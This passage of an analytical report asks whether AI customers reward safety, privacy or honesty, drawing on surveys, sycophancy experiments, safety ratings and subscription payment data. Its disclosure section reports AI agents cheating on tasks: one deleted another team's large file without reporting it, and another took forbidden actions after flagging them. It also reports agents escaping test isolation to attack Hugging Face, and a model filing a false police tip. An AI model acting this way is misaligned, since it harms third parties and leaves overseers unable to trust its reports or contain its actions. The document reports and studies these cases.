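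*Beyond Benchmarks* also reports how 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would respond to a 25% price rise. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor, 36% would move to a cheaper plan or stop using AI tools, and the rest would keep their plan. The survey had no similar question about a safety failure. Even the price answers may overstate how many would leave, since fewer than half of the Reddit users who threatened to leave in 2023 did so.

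Some users don't choose their provider. Among Copilot users with a paid plan in Zou's survey, only 28% had bought it themselves. The rest had a plan from an employer or school, so they can complain about the provider, but only the organisation can cancel the plan.

### Trust in a provider

Claude did best when Zou asked people to rank the providers they trusted. Of those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher, and 66% put it above Gemini. Claude has only 7% of the market, far less than it would have if trust decided which assistant people used.

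One reason it doesn't may be that few people have tried Claude. Only 41% of those who knew of Claude but didn't use it placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou calls this trust earned through use, which would fit the search experiment in which people had to try Bing before they would choose it. But people who already trust a company are also more likely to try its product, and Zou accepts that a single survey can't separate the two explanations. The gap is smaller for ChatGPT (24 percentage points, compared with 35 for Claude) because more of its non-users (54%) rank it in their top three.

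It is also unclear what users could have learned, since the survey was mainly about whether a provider would handle information responsibly, which nobody can observe by chatting with its product. If using an assistant does make people trust the company more, that may just be because they like the answers.

### Putting a price on privacy

To find out what users would pay for, Zou asked each participant six times to choose between two imaginary subscription plans or take neither. The plans varied at random in monthly price and in whether people would review the conversations, whether the company would train its models on them, and whether answers would contain sponsored content.

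Zou analysed the choices with a conditional logit, a statistical model that gives each plan a score. The score, V, falls as the price rises and falls further for each feature that people dislike. The chance that someone picks plan A over plan B is

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B)).

Fitting the model means finding the effects on V that best explain the choices people made. Suppose each dollar lowers a plan's score by 0.04 and human review lowers it by 0.45, which is roughly what Zou's results imply. If two plans cost the same and differ only in human review, about 61% of people will choose the one without it. If that plan costs $11.25 more, the two scores are equal and people split evenly. Avoiding human review is therefore worth 0.45 / 0.04, or $11.25 a month. The survey's exact estimates were:

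| What users would pay to avoid | Value per month | Share of choices in which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |

Price was the main reason for the other choices. Users cared most about keeping other people from reading what they wrote. They valued avoiding human review at $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks, compared with $9.45 for tasks that were not sensitive. They put the lowest value on avoiding training on their conversations, although training gets more attention from regulators.

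In the decision rule from the theory section, s is the value a user puts on a rival's extra safety over a year. The equivalent value would be about $134 for a rival that differed only in avoiding human review, and about $36 for one that differed only in not training on conversations. A user with little to move might switch for $134, but one who had to spend an evening transferring files and instructions could easily value that time at more than $36.

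These values are probably higher than what people would actually pay. Nobody had to pay, and the plan descriptions told participants exactly what each company would do with their data, which customers rarely know. Zou also left out the choices in which people rejected both plans. If the people who made those choices were the most reluctant to pay, leaving them out makes participants look less sensitive to price and raises the dollar values. An average also doesn't show how many people would pay that much, which a provider needs to know to predict how many customers it might lose.

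### Concern and action

More than 80% of the users said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations. But about 60% didn't know whether their own assistant's provider trained on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

Zou counted how many of five privacy measures each person had taken: using temporary chats, deleting history, controlling the assistant's memory, using it while signed out, and paying for a more private plan. People who knew their provider's training policy had taken 0.34 more measures on average than otherwise similar people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with only 0.17 more. Zou concludes that users fail to act because they lack information, not concern.

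That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison depends on the units. The four-point difference between the bottom and top of the concern scale corresponds to 0.67 more measures, about twice the effect of knowing the policy. Taking action could also lead people to learn the policy, since someone who opens the privacy settings to delete their history may find out about the training policy there. All the factors in the analysis together explain only 18% of the variation between users.

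All five measures also let the user stay with the same provider. A worried customer who deletes old conversations has neither left nor complained, so the provider has little reason to change its policy. Privacy settings may even make users less likely to leave, since they can reduce the risk themselves. Users have no similar setting to protect them from a model that the company tested carelessly.

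### Safety without a price

Zou's experiment measured the monetary value people put on privacy and advertising, but did not measure what they would pay to reduce the chance of dangerous advice, or to use a company that tested its models thoroughly and kept its promises.

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems for medical treatment, bank loans or education. Each system came with short descriptions of four ethical principles, from a list of eleven that included privacy, fairness and avoiding harm. Privacy had the largest effect on people's choices, and avoiding harm came fifth. By the paper's formula, people would choose a system designed to avoid harm over an otherwise identical one designed for solidarity, the least valued principle, only about 54% of the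 time. Avoiding harm mattered about twice as much when the system was for medical treatment.

Preferences varied widely around these averages. Carroll and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by their choices. One group, 8% of the total, would choose the harm-avoiding system about 89% of the time in the same comparison. The largest group, at 47%, showed almost no preference between principles. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these people may trust institutions to deal with such problems. But participants who clicked through the choices without reading them would produce the same pattern, so the true share of indifferent users could be lower.

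The systems had no prices, so the experiment can't show how much even the most safety-conscious group would pay for safety. The plan for an experiment registered as *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* includes assistants from a public-sector provider, which is one aspect of governance, and estimates of what people would pay for particular features. None of these studies estimates the dollar value people place on a lower risk of accidents or on better testing, although a choice experiment like Zou's could easily include both.

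People say they want safe AI when researchers ask about laws instead of products. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in seven countries and found that citizens generally put safety before innovation and preferred public oversight to self-regulation by companies. Someone can hold these views and still never switch providers over safety, because one customer's departure would hardly affect a company, whereas a law would make every company safer.

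### Whether users reward flattery

Sycophancy is a more direct test of how customers respond to a defect, because users experience it themselves. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, however, only 5 of 170 answers about the most frustrating limitation of AI chatbots concerned sycophancy, while 26 concerned censorship, such as refusals of harmless requests.

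*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read a chatbot's response to an imaginary dispute in which most people would think the user was wrong. In the other, participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. In both, people who received flattering answers rated them about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. They also trusted the model more, even though its answers left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

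Many participants didn't recognise the flattery. Overall, they called the sycophantic model "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the other model. This makes Zou's trust rankings harder to interpret, because an assistant could earn users' trust by agreeing with them.

However, in the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues had instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Most people would probably prefer a flattering chatbot to one that condemned them whatever they had done. Each participant also talked to only one of the two chatbots, so nobody had to choose between them.

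In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem with three chatbots, without telling them how the chatbots differed. One agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user's reasoning. After a short conversation with each, 54.6% wanted to continue with the one that agreed with them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

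In a separate three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used the sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Users could easily notice feeling understood by a chatbot, but they would hardly notice such a small difference in satisfaction, let alone trace it to the chatbot.

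### Why one experiment found no demand for more

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a different result. They gave 1,510 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or dividing a payment with a stranger. Before some of these decisions, participants talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one with an extra instruction to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. Afterwards, they said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone some reason to answer honestly.

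Participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more sycophantic chatbot again, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The model mattered more, since participants were about 5 points more likely to want the newer GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the points it raised supported what the user was leaning towards, and the extra instruction increased this to 77%. The study therefore tested whether people wanted more flattery than they already get, not whether they would accept less. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so its higher ratings suggest that people prefer the usual amount of flattery to much less of it.

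In an experiment, Naveed and Fain assigned 200 people to discuss political questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. The ordinary version had no special instructions, two had instructions to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had instructions to put accuracy before agreement. People were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the ordinary one (3.76 versus 4.41 out of 5), and they trusted it less. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one.

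In separate tests without participants, Naveed and Fain repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version gave the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. The people in the discussions gave no sign of minding that the most sycophantic version was unreliable, but they were talking about matters of opinion and may have had no chance to notice.

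| Study | Task | Comparison for the sycophantic chatbot | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Conflicts with other people | A chatbot that took the other side | Ratings of one chatbot | Higher ratings for the sycophantic one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal problems | A neutral chatbot and a challenging one | Choice after trying all three | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |
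| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decisions, many about money | An ordinary, already sycophantic chatbot | Wish to use the same chatbot again | Slightly less demand for the more sycophantic one |
| Naveed and Fain | Political discussions | An ordinary chatbot and an accuracy-first one | Ratings of one chatbot | No gain over the ordinary one, but higher satisfaction than with the accuracy-first one |

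The difference in baseline explains most of the conflict. People like a chatbot more when its flattery rises from a low level to the usual one, but not when it rises further. The task probably matters too. Someone describing a quarrel may want sympathy, while someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number, and Conlon and Schwardmann paid a bonus for correct answers on several of their tasks. The studies also asked different questions. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people which chatbot they most wanted to keep talking to, which may favour chatbots that are pleasant to talk to over ones that give good advice.

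The harm from ordinary flattery also seems to vary by task. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the ordinary chatbot on average made people's answers to questions with a right answer more accurate, and it moved their decisions away from their first inclination. People who use AI mainly for questions with a right answer may have little reason to leave a sycophantic provider. People who ask it about their relationships have more reason to leave, but they are also the most likely to enjoy flattery.

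A provider that made its models much less sycophantic would therefore risk lower ratings, and perhaps protests like those over GPT-4o. Keeping the friendly tone might avoid some of this reaction, since Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the accuracy-first version because it disagreed or because of how it spoke to them.

Customers who wanted to avoid flattery altogether would have had trouble finding a provider to switch to. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model raised more points for the user's side than against it. They suggest that companies may already have set sycophancy at about the level users like. If so, competition has helped produce the kind of market Hirschman warned about, in which every firm has the same defect.

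## Safety tests and company disclosures: what customers can find out

Customers who want to leave a provider over safety need to know which rival is safer, and few can investigate this themselves. Most users in Zou's survey didn't even know their own provider's policy on training data. Customers therefore depend on outside testers, ratings and what the companies choose to publish.

### How often agents cheat

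On 1 December 2026, the startup Gray Swan began publishing its safety tests of AI models for free. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, where an AI agent finds a way to get credit for a task without doing it properly.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at each variant. Gray Swan counts it as cheating if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

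Of the 20 models in the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap between the top and bottom of the list is too large to be explained by chance, but differences of a few points among those seven mean little. A model that cheated in one of five attempts at a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%. The confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

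Much of that difference is within one company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a customer who moved to it from Gemini 3.8 Flash would cut the cheating rate by 55 percentage points. Switching from Flash to xAI's Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9% of runs, would cut it by only 12 points. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 also cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A customer can therefore learn fairly little from the provider's name alone.

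The ranking also changes with the hazard. Another of Gray Swan's benchmarks measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed at 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model.

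Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also stops customers from checking them. It pays for the public tests itself while selling private evaluations to AI developers, and it is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. It published a poor result for Nvidia's model, which is some reassurance about its independence.

A model that rarely cheats on ordinary tasks may still cheat on other kinds of tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests, counting any action that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. It used another AI model to read the transcripts. That monitor can miss cases, so the institute treats its results as lower bounds. Every model tested tried to cheat, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took those actions.

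### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a questionnaire that the companies could answer. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, such as current harms and governance. Seven experts graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

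The table compares five companies that have results from both organisations.

| Company | Future of Life Institute grade (score) | Gray Swan cheating rates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 4.1% for its two best models, 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 8.0% to 19.5% for Gemini 4 models, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
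| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Between 16.6% and 44.1%, the range for the four models that anyone can download |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 50.9% for Grok 4.7 |

When each company is represented by its best model, the two rankings differ only in whether Anthropic or OpenAI comes first. But Google falls from third place to last if it is represented by Gemini 3.8 Flash instead. Five companies are also too few to show that a good grade predicts well-behaved models.

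The grades partly measure openness. Information sharing accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators, so a company could raise its grade by publishing more without changing its models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform. The Future of Life Institute, citing Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, says stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do, but it has to rely on such statements for some of its evidence. Its grades are more useful to customers who worry about governance and future models than to those who want a reliable agent today.

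Even those customers may have no better provider to switch to. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-ranked companies, have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development near certain danger limits. A customer who left one of them over this could only move to another that had done the same, or to a company with a worse grade.

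### What stays out of sight

Customers and most outside testers see only the models a company has released. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had far more powerful unreleased models, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Axios also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely.

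AI models can already harm outsiders during internal testing. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged messages and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Faisal's timeline, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that OpenAI's teams had noticed agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a six-day outside investigation at OpenAI. The investigation concentrated on the week of the attack, so the public knows much less about the earlier warnings.

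Sometimes the company doesn't know about a problem either. Also in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). In August Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A customer comparing providers during those months could not have learned about the gap from anyone.

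Companies also publish less than they know. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version, in which the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate of just under 2, but it left out how close to 2 the company thought it might be.

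This matters to customers who care about governance, because Anthropic has committed to watching for such acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Its staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes that conclusion but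 not most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and publishing such details might make the race between companies more dangerous, but the redactions leave customers relying on METR's judgement.

### The penalty for candour

A safer company can look more dangerous than its competitor if it discloses more of its incidents. Suppose one provider has 10 incidents a year and publishes eight, while another has 20 and publishes four. Customers who count published incidents will think the first is twice as dangerous, when it is half as dangerous, and those who switch to the second will punish the safer company.

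In the earlier rule for keeping a safety programme, p is the chance that a failure happens and becomes public. A provider can halve p by preventing half of its failures or by hiding half of them, and hiding them is often cheaper. It can also put less effort into looking for failures, so that it finds fewer to hide.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a more hopeful argument in 1981. If sellers can prove their quality, the best one will do so, and buyers will conclude that the silent ones are worse. The next best then has a reason to disclose too, and so on until only the worst stays silent. This works if buyers know that every seller has something to disclose. But an AI provider that reports no incidents may have had none, missed them or hidden them, and customers can't tell which.

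Some readers give companies credit for candour. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found some of the company's disclosures alarming but came away with a moderately better opinion of Anthropic because it had not been obliged to make them. His conclusion assumes that Anthropic did not leave out the worst, and he reached it after studying a 186-page document, which few customers will do. The Future of Life Institute also rewards openness in its marks for information sharing, but someone who reads only a headline about a false police tip will not see those marks.

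### What auditors could correct

Outside auditors could remove much of this penalty by examining every company in the same way. Customers could then compare the auditors' findings instead of what each company chose to admit.

Reviews by METR suggest that outside reviewers can help customers judge companies' safety claims. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version as a result. Customers can also compare companies, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

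The company under review has usually had a say in what the public can read. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and they kept their conclusions. For the longer assessment in November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know that some material is missing.

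On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before they have a common standard to apply. The commitments are voluntary and do not cover four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai). Customers will learn little more than that an audit took place unless the companies publish the results in a comparable form.

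The companies will also be hiring the people who judge them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested the effect of this arrangement on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful and the factories polluted less. However, these factories were responding to a regulator that used the audits, not to customers.

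Government testing might help, but customers may not see that either. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating the most advanced AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, told Axios that the industry needs rules "enforced uniformly and fairly". Such rules would also protect companies from losing customers to less candid competitors.

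### Whether buyers respond to ratings

It is still unclear whether safety ratings change what AI customers buy. Gray Swan's tracker is only days old. The AI Safety Index dates from 2024, but its stated aim is reputational pressure, which could work through employees, investors or lawmakers even if no customer reads it.

Restaurants offer better evidence. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving them hygiene grade cards to display in their windows, with an A for an inspection score of at least 90 out of 100. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared restaurants before and after the change, using the different times at which cities within the county required the cards. Inspection scores rose, and diners became more responsive to hygiene. Revenue grew by about 6% at restaurants with an A and fell slightly at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also estimated that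 the cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

That last result has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the cards arrived, and illness fell afterwards whether or not a county used them. This criticism applies only to illness, so customers may still have rewarded better grades, but without becoming measurably safer.

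AI customers have a harder task than diners checking a restaurant's hygiene grade. Diners see one letter at the door, from an inspector who visits every restaurant, and can walk to the next one. AI safety ratings are on websites that most users will never visit, and a company with a bad grade doesn't have to display it. Diners also bear the risk of a dirty kitchen themselves, while a careless AI provider may harm someone other than its customer.

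Deployers are more likely to consult ratings, because they often compare models before signing a contract. InternetUA reports that Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, had such buyers in mind and hopes that providers will compete on safety as well as capability. But a deployer would have to check the ratings again for every new model. Gray Swan lists three Gemini 4 models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, and two of them, Neon and Hydrogen, had cheating rates of 8.0% and 18.6%.

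## Payment and usage records: how often AI customers switch

Safety ratings are too new to show whether AI customers act on them. Payment records go back further and show how often customers have left a provider for any reason. They also show how customers spent their money, which is better evidence than survey answers about what they would do.

### Card payments to four providers

The largest of these studies uses data from Fiserv, an American card payment processor. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) searched 114 billion transactions by 174 million US consumers, from January 2021 to April 2026, for payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Someone who paid for ChatGPT with a card outside the data would look like a non-customer. To limit this problem, the economists used only months in which a consumer made at least 20 transactions, a sign that the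 data included their main card. That left 82 million consumers, according to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026).

In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid at least one of the four providers, with 2.4% paying OpenAI and 0.5% paying Anthropic. Nearly all who paid were on plans costing $30 a month or less. Other sources also find that few people pay. Bank of America Institute reports about 3% of the bank's customer households, and PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026) reports 4.5% of US consumers.

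Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, but only about 20% of Anthropic's. If many consumers cancelled, OpenAI would lose a larger share of its revenue than Anthropic, which depends more on businesses.

The table shows the share of first-time subscribers still paying after a given time. The figures come from the same study, as reported by Faisal in *Harvard Study* (2026) and by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026).

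| Provider | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% | 65% | 55% | 45% |
| Anthropic | About 65% | About 50% | About 40% | About 30% |
| xAI | About 65% | About 50% | About 40% | About 33% |
| Google | Lowest of the four | Lowest of the four | Lowest of the four | 20% to 25% |

Google's figure is a range because the news report gives 25%, but the lowest annual figure in the study's abstract is 20%. In the same data, Netflix and Spotify kept about 70% of their subscribers for a year.

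OpenAI lost 23 of every 100 new subscribers in the first month and 10 in the second half of the year, so many of those who left were probably just trying the product. Not everyone who left went to a rival. Some may have returned to the free version, received an account from an employer or stopped using AI.

Model releases give better evidence of switching between providers. According to 凤凰网, when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the rate at which people switched to it from a rival or renewed was about 25% higher that month and 23% higher the next. This is a large relative increase, but the rate itself may be small. If 2% of a rival's subscribers switched in an ordinary month, 2.5% would switch in a release month.

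Egan and colleagues also found that paying for several services at once was common but had become less so as each provider's models gained abilities. This makes leaving a provider a clearer signal, because a customer who pays for only one chatbot at a time has to cancel it to switch.

### How easily one chatbot replaces another

Someone who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude may simply like AI, or may find that each makes the other more useful. Egan and colleagues built a model of demand to separate these explanations, using the fact that their data follow the same people over time. In simplified form, the value of having both services is

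v(both) = v(ChatGPT) + v(Claude) + Γ.

The services are complements if Γ is positive and substitutes if it is negative. When they are substitutes, a subscription to one adds less value for someone who already has the other.

Suppose ChatGPT is worth $25 a month to a user, Claude is worth $24, each costs $20 and Γ is −$15. Both together are worth $34 but cost $40, so the user buys only ChatGPT, for a net gain of $5. If a new model raises Claude's value to $27, the user does better by switching, because the net gain from Claude is now $7. A modest improvement is enough to make the user switch because the two services are so alike.

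In these estimates, people differ greatly in how much they value AI, but those who value OpenAI's products highly tend to value Anthropic's highly too (correlation 0.89). As the providers' models became more capable and more similar, consumers increasingly treated them as substitutes. The estimated price elasticity is about −4.6, so a provider that raised its price by 1% would lose about 4.6% of its subscribers. Faisal reports that a provider that raised its price by 10% would lose 46% of its subscribers, but this figure simply multiplies the effect of a 1% rise by ten. If the elasticity stayed constant instead, the loss would be about 35%.

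Customers this sensitive to price also keep a provider's margins thin. By the standard textbook rule, a company facing an elasticity of −4.6 makes the most profit when its margin is 1/4.6 of the price, or about $4.35 on a $20 plan. Actual margins may be lower for now. Brian LeBlanc, an economist at the bank PNC, said in CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* that the big AI companies are competing for market share and will eventually have to find a way to cover their costs. Like the contested provider in the earlier safety-programme example, a provider whose customers can leave easily has less profit to protect.

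Yao, one of the four economists, is a paid consultant to Fiserv, and both Yao and Egan are unpaid members of its advisory council. Yao states that Fiserv did not direct the study's design, analysis or publication. Fiserv has no obvious interest in whether AI subscribers are loyal, so gaps in the data are a bigger concern than these ties. The records leave out free users and business accounts, and may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app store.

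### Why other records show more loyal customers

AI subscribers look much more loyal in two other sources. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses emailed receipts from a panel of Americans. Of 40,857 people who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025, 80.4% were still active ChatGPT subscribers six months later, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who were paying for both. PNC found in its own data that AI subscriptions were "getting stickier" and lasted seven months on average.

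| Source | Whose subscriptions | Period | When a subscription counts as active | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and colleagues | People paying OpenAI for the first time | Cohorts in data from January 2021 to April 2026 | Card payments continue | 55% after six months |
| YipitData | Everyone subscribed to ChatGPT on one date | January to June 2026 | A receipt in the past 45 days, or a direct sign-up in the past 400 days with no visible cancellation | 80.4% or 72.5% after six months |
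| PNC | Households paying for generative AI | Compared with the previous year | Payments in the bank's data | Seven months on average |

The choice of sample can explain most of the gap between 55% and 80.4%. Egan and colleagues count from the first payment, so their figures include everyone who tries ChatGPT and quickly drops it. YipitData starts with people subscribed on a particular day, many of whom had already stayed past that early period. Of 100 new OpenAI subscribers in the card data, 55 remain after six months and 45 after a year. So 82% of those who last six months (45 out of 55) last another six, close to YipitData's 80.4%.

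Not everyone in YipitData's sample had been subscribed that long. If people had joined at a steady rate over the previous six months and then left at the rates in the card data, about 72% of those still subscribed on a given day would remain six months later. Including people who had subscribed earlier would bring the figure closer to 80%.

Retention estimates also depend on who counts as an active subscriber. Someone who subscribed directly in December 2025 and cancelled in March would still count as active in June if YipitData never saw the cancellation. YipitData warns that this can make retention look too high. The rule could also make retention look too low, because a continuing subscriber whose only visible sign-up was in March 2025 would stop counting as active after 400 days. In card data, a subscriber who starts paying through an app store, or with a card outside the data, looks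 like someone who has cancelled.

Part of the gap may be a real change in behaviour. Egan and colleagues could follow subscribers for a full year only if they had joined by April 2025, when the models were less capable. YipitData's figures are for the first half of 2026, so they should be higher if subscribers have become more loyal as the models improved.

PNC's average of seven months is consistent with the card study, in which new OpenAI subscribers pay for about seven of their first 12 months on average, even though more than half have left by the end. The average alone can't show whether people had become more loyal, because it also depends on the age of the service and the number of new subscribers. It tends to rise as a service gets older, since no subscription can be longer than the service has existed. But if PNC included subscriptions that were still running, many new ones would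 lower the average, and CBS News reports that the share of households paying for AI had risen about 155% in a year.

YipitData also tracked people who were paying for both services. After six months, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% had kept only ChatGPT. By subtraction, about two-thirds still appeared to pay for both, although missed cancellations may inflate that number. Claude did better among people who dropped one of the two, but they were an unusual group. They made up fewer than 6% of the ChatGPT subscribers in the sample and had already shown interest in an alternative by paying for it.

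### Subscribers who forget to leave

Even a perfect count of subscribers would include both people who are satisfied and people who have forgotten they are paying. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses payment card replacements to tell them apart. A subscription normally renews unless the customer cancels it, but when a bank replaces the card, for example because it has expired, the customer has to act to keep the subscription.

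Across ten subscription services, cancellations were much higher in the months when customers' payment cards were replaced. A new card doesn't make a service worse, so it would have had little effect if everyone had been deciding each month whether to continue. Many people had evidently been paying for something they no longer wanted enough to renew.

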